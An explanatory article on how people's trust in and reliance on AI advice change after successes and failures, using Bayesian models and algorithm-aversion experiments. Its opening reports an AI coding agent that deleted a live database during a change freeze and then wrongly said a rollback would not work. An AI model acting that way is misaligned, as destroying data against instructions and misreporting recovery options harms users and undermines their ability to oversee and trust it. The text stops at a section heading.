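# How people change their reliance on AI advice after it succeeds or fails

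## Trust, reliance and how experiments measure them

People who take advice from an AI system must decide how far to follow each output. They seldom know beforehand how reliable the system is, so they give its answers more or less credence as earlier ones prove right or wrong. Researchers studied this kind of learning well before chatbots, in people using autopilots, factory controllers and statistical forecasts. Some experiments find algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err choose a worse human forecaster over it. Others find algorithm appreciation, in which people give the same advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm. These findings may differ partly because the experiments measured different things.

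A case from July 2025 shows the decision people face when an AI that has just failed gives them advice. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing an AI coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted his live database during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked whether he could restore the database to an earlier state, the agent answered that a rollback would not work.

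After watching the system fail badly, Lemkin had to decide how much to trust its next answer. It is not obvious how much the failure should have counted. Deleting the data was a failure to obey an instruction, while the answer about the rollback was a factual claim, and a system can be poor at one and good at the other. In *Remediation*, a blog post on what happens after AI errors, Vanlightly writes that Lemkin went against the advice, ran the rollback and got his data back. Lemkin's remarks to Fortune suggest that he had believed the agent for a while first. Knowing what he knew by then, he said, "I would have challenged that". Within days he wrote that AI agents "cannot be trusted". SFist (2025) reported that he also planned to keep using the app, partly because he already knew how to work with it.

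### Why trust and reliance move apart

Trust is a person's expectation that the AI will perform well. Reliance is what the person does with its output: accepting it, moving an estimate towards it, or handing the task over. A person can have little trust in an AI and still keep relying on it without contradiction, as Lemkin did.

The distinction between trust and reliance is older than today's AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research about pilots and plant operators, describes a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude of trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and people act on that intention unless something prevents them. An operator may trust the automation but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to use. People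 sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out.

The same loss of trust can change one sensible person's reliance and not another's, solely because they differ in self-confidence. Suppose a user thinks the AI is right 70 percent of the time on some task and that she is right 85 percent of the time. If she only wants a right answer, she should do the task herself. When the AI makes a mistake, her estimate of its accuracy drops to 60 percent, but her reliance stays at zero. A colleague also starts at 70 percent for the AI but puts his own accuracy at 65 percent, so he hands the task over. After the same mistake, his estimate of the AI also drops to 60 percent, and he starts doing the task himself.

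In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people will use a system, while those who observe only behaviour may infer trust that is not there. They give the example of two experiments on explanations for AI output that both set out to measure "trust". In one, the researchers counted how often participants followed the machine's prediction, and in the other they used a survey scale, so the two experiments measured different things.

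### Weight on advice

For numerical estimates, the usual design is the judge-advisor system, which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The participant, or "judge", makes a first estimate, sees some advice, and then gives a final estimate. The researcher computes

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

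Weight on advice is the fraction of the distance from her first guess to the advice that a judge moves, so 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. In one of the experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received 163 pounds as advice, and guessed again. A judge who starts at 143 pounds and finishes at 151 has moved 8 of a possible 20 pounds, so her weight on advice is 8/20, or 0.4. Every participant saw the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people, so a difference in weight on advice between the groups could not come from the quality of the advice.

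The formula gives a weight above 1 when a judge overshoots the advice and below 0 when the judge moves away from it. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an estimate that such cases make up perhaps less than 5 percent. Logg and colleagues set weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Different behavior can also produce the same average. A group mean of 0.4 could come from ten people who each moved two-fifths of the way to the advice, or from four who adopted it outright and six who ignored it.

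Nor is a high weight good in itself. Someone who first guesses 160 pounds, receives bad advice of 200 and gives it a weight of 0.4 ends at 176. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the error has grown from 4 pounds to 12. How much weight advice deserves depends on how good it is compared with the judge's own estimate. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

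s² / (s² + a²),

where s² is the variance of the judge's errors and a² that of the adviser's. With equally good estimates this comes to 0.5, the benchmark that Logg and colleagues give for advice from one randomly chosen person. An adviser with a third of the judge's error variance deserves 0.75.

### Choosing and delegating

In other experiments, the participant either makes the decision herself or delegates it by letting the AI answer in her place. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people that choice on every trial of three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 30, 60 or 90 percent were right, depending on the task. They distinguish delegation from consultation, in which a person asks for ideas but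 still makes the decision herself. Accepting a line of suggested code without revising it counts as delegation.

Forecasting studies often have participants choose whose forecast will determine their bonus. This is close to a decision that managers face, but a person who picks her own forecast over a model's may either doubt the model or overestimate her own ability. Logg and colleagues separated these two explanations by having some participants choose between the model's forecast and their own, and others choose between the model's forecast and another participant's.

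A choice between one's own estimate and the advice also measures reliance less precisely than a weight does. The judge who moved from 143 to 151 pounds took the advice seriously, but if she had had to pick one number or the other, she would presumably have kept her own and been counted as rejecting the advice.

Where the answers are categories, such as a diagnosis or a yes or no, many researchers count how often the final answer matches the AI's. The trouble, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, is that agreement does not separate people who followed the AI from people who thought the same already. A doctor who had reached the diagnosis before looking at the screen agrees with the AI and has relied on nothing. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, deal with this by looking only at disagreements.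 Their reliance level is the probability that the person ends up with the AI's answer, given that it differed from her own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer).

Measuring reliance requires knowing what the person would have answered without the AI. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's. This makes the effect of the advice easier to isolate, but it differs from much everyday use, where people see the AI's answer first.

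### Ratings and stated probabilities

Researchers measure trust itself by asking people about it. They traditionally use a questionnaire, such as the 12-item scale that Scharowski and colleagues discuss, on which people rate how much they agree with statements about a system. Alternatively, they ask for a number with a definite meaning. Biswas and colleagues did both after every trial. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I trust the system" from 1 to 5 and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to answer the next question correctly.

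For studying learning, a stated probability is more useful than a trust rating because it can be checked. If someone says the AI has a 70 percent chance of being right, and it is right 90 percent of the time, her estimate is 20 points too low. After she sees it succeed or fail, her next estimate can be compared with the result of Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should move a belief. A trust rating of 4 out of 5 may reflect things that a probability leaves out, such as whether people feel safe with a system, but it has no correct value, and there is no standard for how many points one error should lower it.

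### Two users who accept the same number of outputs

None of these measures, averaged over many cases, shows whether a person accepted the AI's right outputs and rejected its wrong ones. For example, suppose an AI gives 100 outputs, 80 of which are right, and two users, Nora and Paul, each accept 80. Nora accepts outputs at random, so on average she accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Paul can usually tell when an output is wrong, so he accepts 76 right ones and 4 wrong ones.

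| | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (overreliance) | 16 | 4 |
| Right outputs rejected (underreliance) | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 4 | 16 |

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Nora does a lot of both. Reliance is calibrated when it is high where the AI is likely to be right and low where it is likely to be wrong, and Paul's comes much closer to this. Both have an average reliance of 80 percent, but they perform very differently at oversight, which is checking AI output with the power to reject it. If every question is yes-or-no, so that rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one, Paul finishes with 92 right answers and Nora with 68, which is 12 fewer than if she had accepted everything.

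Nora seems to rely on the AI both too little, since she does worse than the AI alone, and too much, since she let through 16 of its 20 errors. Guo and colleagues find this contradiction in published research and resolve it by splitting the loss in two. One part comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases.

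To apply their arithmetic to the example, suppose that the user's first answer was the opposite of the AI's on all 100 questions, and that a perfect reader of the information on the screen could spot every error. That reader would score 100 and would follow the AI 80 times, just as Nora and Paul do. Neither of them loses anything through their level of reliance, so the whole shortfall, 32 answers for Nora and 8 for Paul, is discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide this loss by what perfect reading adds to the score of the best blanket policy. Here that policy is to accept every AI answer, which scores 80, so the divisor is 20. Nora's loss is therefore 1.6 and Paul's is 0.4. A figure above 1 means that the person would have scored higher by following the best blanket policy.

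Guo and colleagues also rightly object to judging reliance only by outcomes. If everything a user can see makes an output 95 percent likely to be right, she should normally accept it, even though about one in twenty such outputs will be wrong. Researchers who simply count accepted errors would class those cases as overreliance, just as they would if she had accepted an obvious mistake. This is why "likely" belongs in the definition of calibrated reliance. Counts of accepted errors are still useful because researchers can nearly always obtain them, but a count above zero does not prove that anybody reasoned badly.

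Trust can have the same defect as Nora's reliance. She may believe, correctly, that the AI is right 80 percent of the time. Lee and See would call her trust well calibrated, because it matches what the system can do overall. But it lacks resolution, the degree to which trust distinguishes higher capability from lower. They add that trust can attach to a whole system or to one of its functions, and that it can follow changes in capability closely or lag behind them. Lemkin had a fresh and vivid impression of the whole system when he needed to judge one function, the agent's accuracy about its own recovery tools.

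### From one decision to learning

Most of these measures describe a person at a single moment. Raees and Papangelis observe that most studies treat reliance as a fixed quantity and that few examine how it changes over time. To study learning, a researcher has to measure trust or reliance before and after the AI succeeds or fails, then compare the change with some standard for how large it should have been. The standard here is a rational learner who follows Bayes' rule. The first question is how far people depart from that standard, and in which direction.

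An interface that tells people a system is right 80 percent of the time would correct someone who thought it was right only half the time. It would not help someone who already believes the 80 percent figure but cannot tell which outputs are wrong. If the developer keeps improving the system, both the figure and what users learned from its earlier mistakes go out of date.

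## What a rational user would learn from an AI's successes and failures

A rational user trusts an AI more after a success and less after a failure, and Bayes' rule determines exactly how much, given what she believed beforehand. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that the AI is equally likely to be right on every task and that the user always finds out whether it was. Few real tools meet both assumptions, and a reaction that looks excessive under them can be sensible when they don't hold.

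### How far one outcome should move a belief

Let θ stand for the AI's true rate of right answers. The user does not know θ, so her belief is a distribution over all the values from 0 to 1. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which gives each value a density proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1).

The numbers α and β work like counts of right and wrong answers that she imagines having already seen. The mean of the distribution, α/(α + β), is her probability that the next answer will be right.

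Now she watches the AI give s right answers and f wrong ones. If its true rate is θ, that record has probability θ^s × (1 − θ)^f. Multiplying the prior by this probability, as Bayes' rule requires, gives

θ^(α+s−1) × (1 − θ)^(β+f−1).

This is another beta distribution, with α + s in place of α and β + f in place of β. The user therefore learns by adding 1 to α after each success and 1 to β after each failure. This is called the Beta-Bernoulli model because each outcome comes from a Bernoulli trial, which is any event with two possible outcomes. *The Bayesian Approach to Parameter Learning* (Lucas, 2017) gives the full proof, including the constants left out here.

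The prior is easier to picture through its mean, m = α/(α + β), and its strength, n = α + β, which is the number of imagined past outcomes it is worth. One more outcome then changes the belief from m to

(mn + 1)/(n + 1) = m + (1 − m)/(n + 1) after a success, and

mn/(n + 1) = m − m/(n + 1) after a failure.

Suppose a user thinks the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and her prior has the same weight as seeing eight successes and two failures. One success would raise her estimate to 9/11, or 81.8 percent, while one failure would lower it to 8/11, or 72.7 percent. The failure would change her estimate by 7.3 percentage points, four times as much as the 1.8-point change from a success.

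So a larger drop after a failure is not in itself a bias. A user who thinks the AI is usually right learns little from a success because she already expected it. If m is her estimate of the AI's accuracy, the drop after a failure is m/(1 − m) times the rise after a success, however strong her prior. This ratio is 4 when m is 80 percent and 19 when m is 95 percent. If m were only 30 percent, a success would move her estimate further than a failure. At 80 percent, she expects four rises of 1.8 points for every drop of 7.3 points, which cancel out apart from rounding. They have to cancel out, because if she could predict that her estimate would fall on average, she should have lowered it already.

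Each outcome also changes the user's estimate less as she gains experience. After 90 more outcomes, 72 of them right, the same user still believes the AI is right 80 percent of the time, but her belief now has the weight of 100 outcomes, and a failure lowers her estimate by only 0.8 of a percentage point. She could react strongly to an error in her first week and barely react to the same error three months later, while following the same rule throughout.

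### From belief to choice

Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker follows either the AI or their own judgment, whichever has the higher expected payoff. A user who is right 75 percent of the time and cares only about accuracy would therefore delegate if they put the AI's chance of being right above 0.75. The table shows how one outcome affects such a user, starting from a belief of 0.80.

| Prior strength | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure | Choice after the failure |
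|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.533 | Own judgment |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.727 | Own judgment |
| 20 | 0.810 | 0.762 | AI |
| 100 | 0.802 | 0.792 | AI |

With a prior worth ten outcomes, he should stop delegating after a single failure. With a prior worth 100, he should stop only after seven failures in a row. A single failure is enough to make him stop only if his prior is worth fewer than 15 outcomes. Two people who hold the same opinion of an AI and see the same error can therefore rationally make opposite choices if their priors differ in strength.

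A small change in belief can thus produce an abrupt change in reliance. An observer who saw only the behaviour might think that the user had lost all faith in the AI, when his estimate of its accuracy had fallen by seven points, to just below his estimate of his own. The choice matters little at that point, since the two options differ by 2.3 right answers in a hundred. This is partly why Guo and colleagues measure mistaken reliance by the payoff it loses.

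Averaging over many people hides the jump. If everyone in a large group lowers their belief from 0.80 to 0.727, and their own accuracies are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, only those with accuracies between 72.7 and 80 percent should stop delegating. They make up about 15 percent of the group. The group's delegation rate falls from 60 percent to about 45 percent, which makes it look as if everyone had become somewhat more cautious.

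The threshold also depends on things other than accuracy. If the user would give up five right answers in a hundred to avoid the effort of answering for himself, his threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.70 and he keeps delegating after the failure. Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a fully rational worker who overrides an algorithm to protect his reputation, even when his own information is worse. This makes his forecasts less accurate, although he updates his beliefs correctly. In the model, he overrides more often when the algorithm's quality is more uncertain.

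### How far to move towards numerical advice

A user who gives an estimate can move part of the way to the AI's, so her reliance can change gradually. Suppose she is guessing how much people weigh from photographs, and the standard deviation of her errors is s = 20 pounds, while the AI's is a = 10 pounds. If the errors are unbiased and independent, the formula given earlier, s²/(s² + a²), puts the best weight on the AI's advice at 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. The combined estimate has an error variance of 80, compared with 100 for the AI alone, so even a user who is much less accurate than the AI can improve on its estimate.

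One bad estimate should lower this weight only modestly. Suppose her estimate of the AI's error variance counts as much as ten past errors, and she updates it by averaging in each new squared error. If the AI misses by 30 pounds, the variance estimate rises from 100 to (10 × 100 + 900)/11, or about 173, and the best weight falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If the AI is exactly right, the weight rises only to 0.81. The error changes the weight more than the success does, but she still relies mostly on the AI. An experimenter who asks for revised estimates may therefore see a mild reaction to the same error that makes people switch outright in an experiment on choice.

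Independence is a strong assumption, because a heavy coat in the photograph may mislead both the person and the AI. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of half a century of research, explains that forecasts often have highly correlated errors because they come from similar models and overlapping information. The formula for this case goes back to Bates and Granger (1969), and Yee (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates*, sets it out for estimates of a company's value. In the notation used here,

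best weight = (s² − c)/(s² + a² − 2c),

where c is the covariance of the two errors, equal to their correlation times s times a. With a correlation of 0.3, c is 60 and the best weight in the example rises from 0.80 to 340/380, or 0.89. The user's own guess is worth less to her now because it partly repeats the AI's mistakes.

The best weight is 1 at a correlation of 0.5 and exceeds 1 at higher correlations. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) cites the general rule that the best weights leave the range from 0 to 1 once the correlation is higher than the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. With a correlation of 0.8 the best weight is 1.33, so a user who guessed 143 pounds and saw advice of 163 should answer about 170. This makes sense if she and the AI tend to err in the same direction and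 she errs further, because her lower guess then suggests that both are too low. Weights above 1, which Logg and colleagues cut back to 1 in their experiments, are therefore not always mistakes.

Hardly any user knows these variances, let alone the covariance. Yee warns that errors in estimating them from small samples distort the weights, and Kim and colleagues say this is why estimated "optimal" weights so often do worse than a plain average. A prior helps here as well. *Forecast combinations* describes a method by Clemen and Winkler (1986) that treats a prior view of the error pattern as a chosen number of observations, much as prior strength works in the Beta-Bernoulli model. A user who has seen only five of an AI's estimates may therefore reasonably stay near her starting weight.

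### When reliability changes

The Beta-Bernoulli user gives an answer from last year the same weight as one from this morning, which is a mistake if the developer has replaced the model since then. A simple fix is to multiply her counts of successes and failures by a number r, between 0 and 1, before adding each new outcome. The latest outcome then has a weight of 1, the one before it r, and the one before that r², and the total weight approaches 1/(1 − r). With r = 0.9, she never has more than about ten outcomes' worth of evidence.

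Her updates therefore stop shrinking. Once her original prior has faded, her new belief is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the AI was right. If her belief is 0.80, a failure lowers it to 0.72 and a success raises it to 0.82, even after a thousand uses. An experienced user who reacts to each result as strongly as a beginner may simply believe that the system keeps changing.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, give a more drastic example with r = 0.5. A user starts with one imagined success and one imagined failure, then sees five successes followed by a failure. Without discounting, her estimate of the chance of another success would fall from 0.86 to 0.75 after the failure. With discounting, it falls from 0.75 to slightly below 0.5.

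Discounting older outcomes suits systems whose reliability stays the same for a good while and then shifts. If reliability is fixed, discounting discards useful evidence. ElSalamouny and colleagues also analyse a system that moves between four levels of reliability. They find that discounting does not help when the system changes level on most steps, because recent outcomes are then of little use for predicting the next one and the long-run average is a better guide.

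They prefer to model the shifts directly, with a hidden Markov model, in which the system moves between states that the user cannot see. In their example, the system is right 95 percent of the time in a good state and 5 percent in a bad one. At each step, a system in the good state has a 1 percent chance of turning bad, and one in the bad state has a 25 percent chance of recovering. A user who knows all this but has seen no recent outcomes expects a right answer with probability 0.92. One failure should lower that to 0.65, and a second failure in a row to 0.34. These drops are far larger than the Beta-Bernoulli model would produce, but Bayes' rule requires them if an error may mean that something has broken. Researchers can test whether people react this way by changing an AI's accuracy partway through an experiment.

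### When tasks are partly alike

A chatbot that gets a grammar question wrong may still be good at planning trips. In their delegation experiment, Biswas and colleagues treat it as rational for a user starting a new kind of task to set aside what she learned about the AI on the previous one. This is right only if she thinks the AI's accuracy on one task carries no information about its accuracy on the other.

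Most people would think that it carries some. A hierarchical prior expresses this by splitting her uncertainty in two. She is unsure how good the system is in general, and she is also unsure how far each task departs from that general level. If both uncertainties are roughly bell-shaped, then for every point by which she revises her belief about the first task, she should revise her belief about the second by

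V(system) / (V(system) + V(task)),

where V(system) is the variance of her uncertainty about the general level and V(task) is the variance between tasks. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 and 15 percentage points. The fraction is 100/(100 + 225), or 0.31, so a 10-point fall on grammar should lower her expectations for travel planning by about 3 points. If she thought all tasks were alike, she should carry over everything.

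Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues carried over 3 to 4 points of every 10 from one task to another, which is well within what a hierarchical prior allows. This habit misled them because each of the three scripted accuracies occurred only once, so high accuracy on one task implied lower accuracy on the others. But participants who didn't know the design couldn't have foreseen that, and a general impression of a real product is often informative. Unless researchers also measure how closely people think the tasks are related, the carry-over shows at most that participants didn't know the design.

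### When nobody reveals the right answer

Often the user never learns who was right and sees only whether the AI agreed with her. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, show how much she can get from that. On yes-or-no questions, if she is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

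pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The second term covers the cases in which both are wrong. A user who is right 75 percent of the time and an AI that is right 80 percent of the time will agree 65 percent of the time (0.60 + 0.05). If she treated the agreement rate as the AI's accuracy, she would underrate the AI by 15 points. She can solve for q and get the correct 80 percent if she knows her own accuracy. A user who only guesses learns nothing about the AI's accuracy from agreement, since she will agree with any adviser half the time.

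A user can infer more from whether the AI agrees with her when she is more confident in her own answer. Suppose the AI disagrees with the user whose belief is 0.80 and whose prior is worth ten outcomes. If she was 95 percent sure of her answer, the AI is probably wrong, and her belief should fall to 0.743. If she was only 60 percent sure, the AI is still more likely to be right than she is, and her belief should fall only to 0.793. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do something like this when they have no outcome feedback.

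The method fails when the AI shares the user's mistakes. Suppose that in 100 questions the AI gets 20 wrong, and the user gets the same 20 wrong plus five more. They agree 95 times, so an AI that is 80 percent accurate looks almost perfect to her. If she solves for q as before, she gets an accuracy of 140 percent, from which she should at least realize that the errors are not independent. If their errors overlapped less, she would get a plausible number that was too high, and more agreement would not correct it.

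A user can also reason in a circle if she lets the AI's claims change her views and then judges the AI by those views. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) discusses simulated agents that learn this way. Their beliefs depend on the order in which they receive reports and can end up inaccurate. These agents apply Bayes' rule one report at a time and ignore some of the dependencies between reports. A perfect Bayesian would keep track of every combination of "the claim is true" and "the source is reliable", which would be very hard for anyone to do.

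### Rare and severe failures

Deleting a database is worse than giving a wrong answer, and an AI agent's record of right answers may be little help in estimating the risk of such a disaster. The relevant evidence is the number of uses without one. If the chance of a disaster is p on each use, the chance of k uses in a row without one is (1 − p)^k. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

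Medical researchers use the "rule of three" for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples larger than 30: if none of n patients suffers a given side effect, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its frequency is 3/n. After 100 clean sessions with a coding agent, a disaster rate of 3 percent per session is still compatible with the evidence. A user would need about 3,000 clean sessions to bring the limit down to one in a thousand, though the true rate may be far below the limit. A session counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed any damage.

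A Bayesian version shows why a user can reasonably give up a tool after one disaster. Suppose she starts with a flat beta prior over the disaster rate, equivalent to one imagined disaster and one imagined clean use. After 100 clean uses, her estimate of the rate is 1/102, or just under 1 percent. If the next use is a disaster, the estimate rises to 2/103, or 1.9 percent. Her confidence that the next use will go well has dropped only from about 99 to 98 percent. But if each use saves her an hour and a disaster loses her 80, the expected loss per use has risen from about 47 minutes to about 93, which is more than the hour she saves.

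### Trying the AI in order to learn

The choices so far depended only on the next answer. A user with many tasks ahead has another reason to delegate, since delegating may reveal more about the AI. In the earlier example, the person is right 75 percent of the time, and his belief in the AI has just fallen from 0.80 to 0.727. If he stops delegating now, and can see how well the AI does only when he delegates, his belief will never change from 0.727.

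He could instead give the AI one more try, with an expected loss of 0.023 of a right answer. If it fails, he stops. If it succeeds, his belief rises to exactly 0.75, and he can try again with no expected loss. If it succeeds a second time, his belief rises to 10/13, or 0.769, and he delegates from then on. The chance of two successes in a row is 0.727 × 0.75, or 0.55, and after them he expects to gain 0.019 of a right answer on each later task. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss if at least three tasks remain after the two trials. With 100 tasks to go, he can expect about one extra right answer, and a plan that kept tracking the results would do better.

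It can be rational to use an AI that one believes is slightly worse than oneself, and it can also be rational to give up on one. People who overrate an AI keep using it and discover their mistake, but people who underrate it stop and never see the successes that would have corrected them. Some rational users would therefore be stuck with too low an opinion of the AI. This asymmetry disappears when people see the AI's results even when they don't use it, as in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, who showed participants the AI's answer and the correct one even on trials where they had answered for themselves.

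### What could refute a rational account

With this much freedom, an analyst can make almost any behaviour look rational, most easily by choosing the prior strength after seeing the reaction. If someone's estimate drops from 0.80 to 0.79 after a failure, her prior was as strong as 79 observed outcomes. If it drops to 0.50, her prior was as strong as 1.7 outcomes, and if it does not move, her prior was infinitely strong. Because every drop fits some prior, the fit is not evidence that she updated rationally.

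Researchers can close this loophole by measuring the prior beforehand. Biswas and colleagues asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. In the Beta-Bernoulli model the gap between the two beliefs is 1/(n + 1), where n is the prior strength, so answers of 0.818 and 0.727 imply a strength of 10. Not everyone gives usable answers. When Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate*, they could use such estimates for 440 of 720 combinations of participant and task, and assumed a strength of 10 for another 216. They sensibly repeated the analysis with assumed strengths of 5 and 20. At a belief of 0.80, a strength of 5 implies a drop of 13 points after a failure and a strength of 20 implies a drop of 4, so a participant who dropped by 7 points would seem to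 underreact if the assumed strength were 5 and overreact if it were 20.

A user may also seem to update too little because she does not fully believe the feedback. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) model a person who thinks that a message comes from the stated source only with probability τ and otherwise from some other process. Suppose our user with a prior worth ten outcomes is told that the AI was wrong, but thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the message is a random "right" or "wrong". Her belief should fall from 0.80 to 0.779, whereas it would fall to 0.727 if she fully trusted the message. An update that looks conservative can therefore be ordinary caution about the feedback.

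Noor and Yang note that this explanation has a testable consequence, so it cannot account for every pattern of conservatism. Someone who trusts a message completely should consider only how much more likely it is after a wrong answer than after a right one. Suppose an AI is wrong 20 percent of the time. One warning light comes on for 40 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones, and a second comes on for 4 percent and 1 percent. Each light is four times as likely after a wrong answer, so a user who fully trusts them should raise her probability of an error to 50 percent after either one. But if she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the light is random, coming on half the time whatever the AI does, she should go to 42 percent after the common warning and only 27 percent after the rare one. Noor and Yang compare this to an email in which a colleague asks for money,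 a request so unusual that the recipient starts to doubt the sender. If people react equally to both lights, distrust of this kind does not explain their conservatism.

Noor and Yang cite a result by Shmaya and Yariv (2016) which implies that, for a single probability, some Bayesian account exists as long as the prior lies strictly between the possible posteriors. A user who would lower her belief whether the AI succeeds or fails cannot be Bayesian. But the condition is very weak, and a user who says 0.80 now, 0.82 after a success and 0.50 after a failure would satisfy it.

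To tell whether her beliefs are consistent, researchers also have to ask how likely she thinks each message is. Her present belief must equal the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by those probabilities. If she expects to hear that the AI was right with probability 0.80, the average is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.756, below her present belief of 0.80. Her beliefs would be consistent only if she put that probability at about 0.94. This test works for any prior strength and allows for discounting, related tasks and doubts about the feedback, provided that all the beliefs concern the same future answer. The main complication is that an absurd mistake may reveal more than an understandable one, so researchers need a forecast for each kind.

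Even then, the numbers are only people's reports of their beliefs. Biswas and colleagues stress that a report may stay the same because the belief changed too little to mention. A person with a prior worth 100 outcomes who rounds to the nearest five would report 80 both before and after a failure, even if they had updated their belief perfectly.

Choices alone are even weaker evidence because of the threshold. Someone who drops an algorithm after one error may have an ordinary prior and a decent opinion of their own judgment. A better test is to give people a human adviser and an algorithm that they expect, with equal confidence, to be equally accurate, and then show them the same record for both. If they keep the human and drop the algorithm, what they learned about accuracy can't explain the difference, unless they think the same mistake is a worse sign when a machine makes it.

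## Forecasting experiments: choosing between a person and an algorithm after seeing errors

People who haven't seen a forecasting model's record are often willing to bet money on it, but many change their minds after seeing it make ordinary errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this pattern in *Algorithm Aversion*. Some of the change is rational, because participants started with very high expectations of the model. It is much harder to explain why people also became less willing to use the model after seeing it forecast more accurately than they did.

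### The tasks and the bets

In three of the five experiments, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read eight facts about a real past student, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast the student's percentile rank among classmates. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model from the same data. In the other two experiments, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers, using five facts such as population and the number of major airports.

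The researchers usually assigned people at random to one of four groups. One group watched the model make practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another group made their own forecasts and saw how far off they were. A third group saw both records side by side, and a control group skipped the practice. The admissions task had 15 practice forecasts, and the airline task had 10.

Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. In the first admissions experiment, the choice applied to ten more students, and the 361 participants earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. In the airline task, it applied to a single state, and participants earned $1 for a perfect forecast, minus 15 cents for each rank of error. The researchers ran the airline task with 410 people, then repeated it with 1,036 because they had seen weaker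 results in some similar studies before the first run.

The two remaining admissions experiments were variants of the first. In one, all 206 participants saw both records, and the researchers varied the payment rule. In the other, 354 people each bet on either the model or a stranger from the first experiment, after seeing what that stranger had seen.

*An example data analysis* reanalyzes the published data from the first admissions experiment, and *Reproducing the original findings* does the same for the larger airline experiment. Both give exact counts of the people who chose the model. The table combines these counts with the average confidence ratings that Dietvorst and colleagues report on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

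| What people had seen | Admissions: chose the model | Confidence in model / self | Airline: chose the model | Confidence in model / self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 3.04 / 2.70 | 54% | 3.75 / 2.92 |
| Own forecasts only | 63% | 3.17 / 2.47 | 60% | 3.61 / 2.78 |
| Model's forecasts only | 26% | 2.49 / 2.60 | 44% | 3.34 / 2.83 |
| Both | 23% | 2.63 / 2.66 | 42% | 3.36 / 2.90 |

Most people who had not seen the model perform chose it, so they had no general dislike of algorithms. Seeing it perform cut the share of people who chose it by 40 percentage points in the admissions experiment and by about 15 in the larger airline experiment. The drop was also statistically significant in the smaller airline experiment and in the experiment where the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts. Seeing their own errors did not reliably change people's choices.

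On average, participants would have earned more by choosing the model's forecasts over their own. Their errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90 to 97 percent larger in the airline task. In the first admissions experiment, the average participant would have earned $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own. In the larger airline experiment, they would have earned 49 cents from the model's forecasts and 30 cents from their own.

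Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both records, and 610 of them saw the model finish the practice with the smaller average error. In the first admissions experiment, 61 of 90 people did. The test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report imply that only 19 of those 61 (31 percent) then chose the model. Among people who had never seen it perform, 64 percent chose it. The same calculation for the larger airline experiment gives 45 percent for people who had seen the model do better and 57 percent for people who had never seen it perform. In the smaller airline experiment, people who had seen the model do better also chose it less often, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

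Participants noticed whether the model had won, since only 2 of the other 29 people in the admissions experiment chose it. But even when the model won, fewer people chose it than when participants knew nothing about it.

### How much of this a rational learner would do

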